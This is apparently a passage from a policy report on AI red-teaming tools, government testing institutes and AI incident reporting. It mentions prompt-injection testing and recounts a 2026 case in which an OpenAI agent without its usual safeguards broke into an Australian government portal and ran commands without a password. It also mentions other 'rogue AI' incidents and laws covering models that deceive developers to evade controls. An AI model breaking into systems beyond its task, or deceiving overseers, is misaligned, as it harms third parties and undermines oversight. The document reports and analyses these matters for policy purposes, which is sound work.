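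The workshop post's conclusions about incentives are its most tentative. Making companies liable for harm might lead them to test more carefully, but the harm from an AI output is hard to quantify. Liability might not make companies more transparent, because they could reasonably fear that a detailed record of known weaknesses would help someone sue them. CSET thought narrower rules, such as those to protect children or stop sexual images made without consent, might be more politically feasible.

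### How testing tools shape the results

In October 2025 CSET published a survey of 23 software tools for red-teaming and related evaluations. Eighteen could run tests directly on a model, and the other five could only assist testers, for example by generating prompts. The sample came from contacts in the red-teaming community, so the counts may not hold for the whole market.

Testing tools range from benchmark-style tools to evaluation harnesses. A benchmark-style tool sends a fixed set of prompts, which is convenient, but it can't easily adapt to a conversation or to new attacks. NVIDIA's Garak, for instance, focuses on prompt injection, in which attackers use unusual text to make a model disregard its earlier instructions. An evaluation harness, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides the software for running tests that the team writes itself. A harness can fit many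 more situations, but a team without programmers may be limited to whatever comes with it.

Every tool therefore has a built-in threat model, which may not match the danger the team cares about. CSET compared this to testing a bank vault. A red team with lockpicks can test whether burglars could get in, but would learn little about whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the door. A tool might test whether outsiders can trick a company's AI assistant into emailing them confidential data. An assistant that passes could still delete important files on its own while working for an honest employee, and its score, though accurate, would not be evidence about that risk.

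Scoring is another weak point. More than half of the 18 evaluation tools used AI to judge the target's answers, and none had explicit infrastructure for human scoring. AI scorers are fast and judge meaning better than simple word matching does, but they can be biased or miss another model's mistakes. The survey found that no tool's documentation discussed how reliable the scores were. If a scorer overlooked one harmful answer in five, a model that gave harmful answers to 10% of the prompts would appear to do so for only 8%, and nobody would notice the error unless people checked a sample of the answers.

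The survey also expressed doubt that AI was creative enough to be a good red-teamer. That doubt has held up less well. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) notes that by July 2026 OpenAI had built an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its models. A stronger attacker finds more weaknesses, but it still needs a suitable threat model and a reliable way to score what it finds.

### Developers, auditors or governments

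Developers are in the best position to run many of these tests because they have the model without its safeguards and can repeat a test whenever something changes. They also have a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing failures. But they choose which harms to look for and who looks for them, and they can be in a hurry to launch, as witnesses at Toner's hearing described. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by outside firms they choose.

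The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, included an idea similar to Toner's licensed auditors. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the largest developers would have to hire a licensed organization to judge every six months whether their safety practices were adequate. Other large developers would need an auditor only to certify that they followed their own published framework.

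King expects competition to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might want one that is easy to satisfy, and the bill would let each developer choose its own. The threat of losing a license is a better safeguard, if officials can recognize shoddy work.

A government institute does not depend on developers for business, and it can draw on secret information about weapons and hostile groups. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Testers first run automated tests, which take a few days. If these suggest a worrying jump in a model's abilities, testers spend one or two weeks trying to draw out more of them, with some expert red-teaming.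 The most serious cases get several weeks of testing, which can include uplift studies.

This saves effort, but the institute acknowledges that a dangerous model might slip past the automated tests and never reach the experts. It calibrates its AI graders against scores from human experts, a kind of check that CSET's survey found missing from the documentation of other tools. It also thought the science was too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe.

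The US AI Safety Institute, created within NIST under Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's work as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessing foreign systems. In 2026 the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

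The center has skilled staff but no power to make a company cooperate or act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's most advanced model days before the Commerce Department forced the company to take the model offline in June 2026. The results apparently had little influence on that decision, which resulted from a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president. The British institute also lacks regulatory powers, but it has almost six times the money, more than three times the staff and more influence within its government. Anthropic and OpenAI credited it with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models and credited the American center with none.

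The American center's independence is also in doubt. The White House removed a new director after four days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned within months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

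Outsiders have little way to judge, because in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. However, NIST's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models was finished in August but still secret on September 10.

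CSET wrote little about the institutes themselves and did not say what powers they should have. It mostly gave them technical advice. Red-teaming was the first of six topics in CSET's *Comment on NIST RFI Related to the Executive Order Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, sent to NIST in February 2024. In *RFI Response*, Batalis and Venkatram (2024) advised the US institute on AI models for chemistry and biology, the kind of specialized system that discussions of red-teaming often leave out.

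NIST has begun to write the shared guidance that CSET asked for. It sought comments until March 2026 on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". A NIST draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

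## What counts as an AI incident, and who should report it

Testing before release misses some failures, and officials learn about those only if someone reports them. A reporting rule therefore has to define which events it covers and who must report them.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

In January 2025 CSET published *AI Incidents*, in which Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase distinguished three terms:

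- An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm.
- A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, either by chance or because someone intervened.
- A hazard is an unsafe condition that could lead to harm but has not yet produced an event.

Harm here means injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

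Most of this wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that published definitions in 2024. The OECD treats near misses as a kind of hazard. Dixon and Frase separated near misses from hazards because they wanted organizations to be required to report incidents and near misses, while reports of hazards would generally be voluntary. A near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome, so investigators can learn as much from it and may also find out what prevented the harm.

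Their report doesn't fully separate hazards from near misses. Its formal definition of a hazard keeps the OECD's wording, which includes events that could plausibly lead to harm, so it also covers near misses. The two terms are distinct only if a hazard is a condition, as the main text describes it.

Dixon and Frase give the example of a fake AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread on social media in May 2023. A financial news site reported it as real, and the US stock market dipped briefly. They class this as an incident. The definition needs the words "use" and "indirectly" to cover it, because nothing malfunctioned and the harm came through people who shared the image and sold stock. The harm was small, since prices soon recovered, but the definition has no minimum severity.

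In the other example, a driverless car fails to stop at a stop sign but the intersection happens to be empty, which makes it a near miss. It would still be a near miss if a safety driver had braked in time, but it would be an incident if the car had hit a cyclist. An engineer who discovers in advance that the car's cameras misread faded signs has found a hazard.

These lines are harder to apply to a chatbot. Suppose one tells a thousand people the wrong dose of a medicine. Each answer could have led to an injury, so read literally, the rule would make the company report a thousand near misses. Some may be incidents, but the company doesn't know what people did with the advice. Dixon and Frase kept broader risks out of mandatory reporting because they feared too many reports. Near misses could cause the same problem unless the regulator sets a threshold or accepts one report for the whole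 series.

### The harm framework and the AI Incident Database

CSET's AI Harm Framework of July 2023, by Mia Hoffmann and Frase, used a narrower definition that required harm to be directly linked to the behavior of an AI system. The stock market case is harder to fit under that definition. The framework divided harm into tangible kinds, such as injury, and intangible kinds, such as discrimination. The 2025 report replaced this division with seven OECD categories, because more descriptive labels would make the combined data more useful.

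Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms, label some entries using a taxonomy based on CSET's framework. By September 2023, the database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). The paper discloses that Frase sits on the board of the organization that oversees the database.

The report nevertheless acknowledged the database's limits. The database depends on the public to submit news stories, so it omits incidents that journalists don't cover, and journalists rarely know how a system was trained or tested. The other large collection, the AIAAIC Repository, classifies harm differently, so the two are hard to compare.

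### Three ways to report

Dixon and Frase proposed hybrid reporting, which combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, because each kind misses something:

- Mandatory reports miss events outside the legal definition, including new kinds of harm that lawmakers did not foresee.
- Voluntary reports miss events that organizations have no incentive to reveal.
- Citizen reports, which come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups, miss events that outsiders cannot see.

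The fake explosion image shows why citizen reports are useful, since the maker of the image generator might never have learned what someone did with it. But no citizen could have reported a failure inside a company's own research program.

All three channels would need common minimum requirements, which American hospital reporting lacks. More than half the states base their mandatory reporting on the same list of serious medical events, but some add, remove or redefine items, so nobody can simply add up the totals. Under the CSET proposal, one federal authority would set the basic definitions and required information, and each agency could add questions for its own field. Common requirements matter more for AI than for most products because hospitals, banks and carmakers may all use the same model, and someone might notice a shared flaw only by comparing their reports.

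Dixon and Frase also wanted an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The first report often comes from the organization that caused the problem, which may not yet know why it happened. Their example was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and recommends changes but can't force anyone to adopt them. A separate road safety regulator has that power. They suggested that AI systems could carry something like a flight recorder to save technical data from the time of an incident, though they expected companies to worry about trade secrets.

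### The evidence from hospitals and cars

The case for mandatory reporting depends heavily on two comparisons, one of them between medical reporting systems. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse medical events between 1998 and 2003. In a similar period, the voluntary national system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from New York.

The first figure is about 63 times the second, but New York's list was broader. The Joint Commission collects only events that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. A like-for-like comparison would probably still show a large gap. If only one in ten of New York's events had been that severe, there would have been about 1,100 severe events, and the voluntary system would have missed more than four in five of them.

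The other comparison is with cars. Between 2016 and 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. It then ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes, and received 522 reports. Dixon and Frase date these reports from July 2021 to May 2023, but the NHTSA summaries they cite came out in June 2022, so the reports probably cover less than a year.

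That makes the increase look steeper, but it still compares investigations with reports, and an agency investigates only some of the crashes it hears about. The later total also includes more highly automated vehicles, and more cars with these systems were on the road by then. The order gave the regulator many cases to examine, but the figures can't show how many of them it would have missed otherwise.

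New York used its incident-reporting data to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or body part, and such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, there would have been about a 14% chance of a drop at least that large. The drop is encouraging but too small to prove that reporting makes people safer.

### Filling in the template for a real case

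The 2025 report lists nine components that every mandatory incident report should contain. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website in June 2026, and the case is a good test of these components because parliament has released nearly 100 pages of correspondence about it.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health program. It got the server to carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

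The table gives the nine components and what is publicly known about each.

| Component | What the report should contain | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Open to dispute |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic, reputational, public interest, human rights or psychological | Public interest and reputational, if any |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical causes, and others such as misuse or weak governance | A flaw in the portal and an agent without the usual safeguards; why the agent broke in is blank |
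| Severity | Whether the harm can be undone, how acute it was, who bore it, how many were exposed, how long it lasted, how often it occurred, and whether people could opt out | Direct effects minor; most of the detailed fields are blank |
| Technical information | Documents describing the system, the model and the training data | Blank, except that the model was not public |
| Context | Purpose, sector, dates, place, who reported it, and existing safeguards | Mostly known; the portal's own protections are blank |
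| People and organizations | Who built, ran and deployed the AI, and who was affected | OpenAI and Services Australia; the full list of those affected is blank |
| Response | What was done afterward | OpenAI reviewed old runs and sent a warning; Services Australia investigated and strengthened its security |
| Ethical impact | An assessment using a UNESCO or OECD method | Blank |

Even the first field is difficult to fill in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), and the information the agent took has since become public (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). One could call the break-in itself a harm, or a near miss because the portal happened to hold nothing sensitive. CSET's proposal would have required OpenAI to report it either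 way. If the law covered only incidents, a company could argue it had nothing to report.

Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems might have been compromised, which is another reason the list of people affected is uncertain. The government has withheld its full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Some of the missing details may therefore be in confidential files, but an independent investigator would most need to publish the cause and the technical information for other developers to learn from the case.

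The template also omits the dates when the developer discovered the event and told anyone about it, though it includes the dates of the event itself. Delays in discovery and disclosure were what angered the Australian government most. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of old test and training runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia. It used an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

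A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened only the 29 days. The company would have needed better monitoring to shorten the first 54 days. A single official address for urgent reports could have helped with the rest.

### Burden, vagueness and blame

Dixon and Frase wanted the categories to be simple and adaptable, and allowed a shorter form for citizens, but firms may still object that nine components are a lot of paperwork. The burden would be light for a company the size of OpenAI. A small clinic that uses someone else's diagnostic software would find reporting harder because it doesn't have the technical documents. A sensible rule would make the developer supply them.

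A more serious objection is that the definitions are vague. Almost any widely used product "indirectly" harms someone, and it would be unfair to punish a firm for misjudging what counts as harm to a community. A severity scale would help, but Dixon and Frase left that for later work. Until one exists, a regulator could require reports only for a specific list of events and keep reporting voluntary for the rest.

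In 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, recommended concentrating on concrete and severe events, such as deaths and national security risks. Dixon and Frase objected that this left out intangible harms such as biased decisions, which they considered just as damaging and common. Some biased decisions are clear incidents, as when a store's facial recognition system wrongly flags a shopper as a thief. But bias in hiring or lending often appears only in statistics about thousands of decisions, none of which looks like an incident by itself, so regular audits are more likely to find it than incident reports.

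Fear of blame could also discourage honest reports. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back and looked, and harsh penalties might lead other companies to look less carefully. In American aviation, pilots and other staff can voluntarily report mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats who receives reports, whether reporters are anonymous and what action follows as separate design choices. A government could therefore punish companies for hiding serious incidents and still protect employees who report smaller ones.

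OpenAI's recent record suggests that goodwill alone is not enough. In September 2026 it disclosed six incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it disclosed four more. It rated two of these as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

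### Incident duties in current law

When CSET published its hybrid proposal, the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. The final law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, will normally have 15 days to report, but lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Like CSET's definition, the EU's covers harm that AI causes indirectly. It also covers violations of fundamental rights, but not near misses.

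California's SB-53 applies only to developers of frontier models, who must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed yet. The state must also accept reports from the public, so California has two of CSET's three channels. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report when it takes effect in January 2027.

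None of these laws creates an investigator like the NTSB, and none would clearly have covered a breach like the Australian one. Nobody died or was injured, no infrastructure stopped working, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. Including near misses, as CSET does, would therefore have made a practical difference.

Australia had no such duty either. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that reporting breaches by their agents was currently voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to penalize companies that do not report quickly. For now, the official recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require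 AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

The Australian plan would cover "misaligned behavior", meaning behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions, whether or not it causes harm. The Medicare breach would qualify without anyone having to decide whether it was an incident or a near miss. The plan could also cover every case of a coding agent editing the wrong file, so Australia will need a threshold too.
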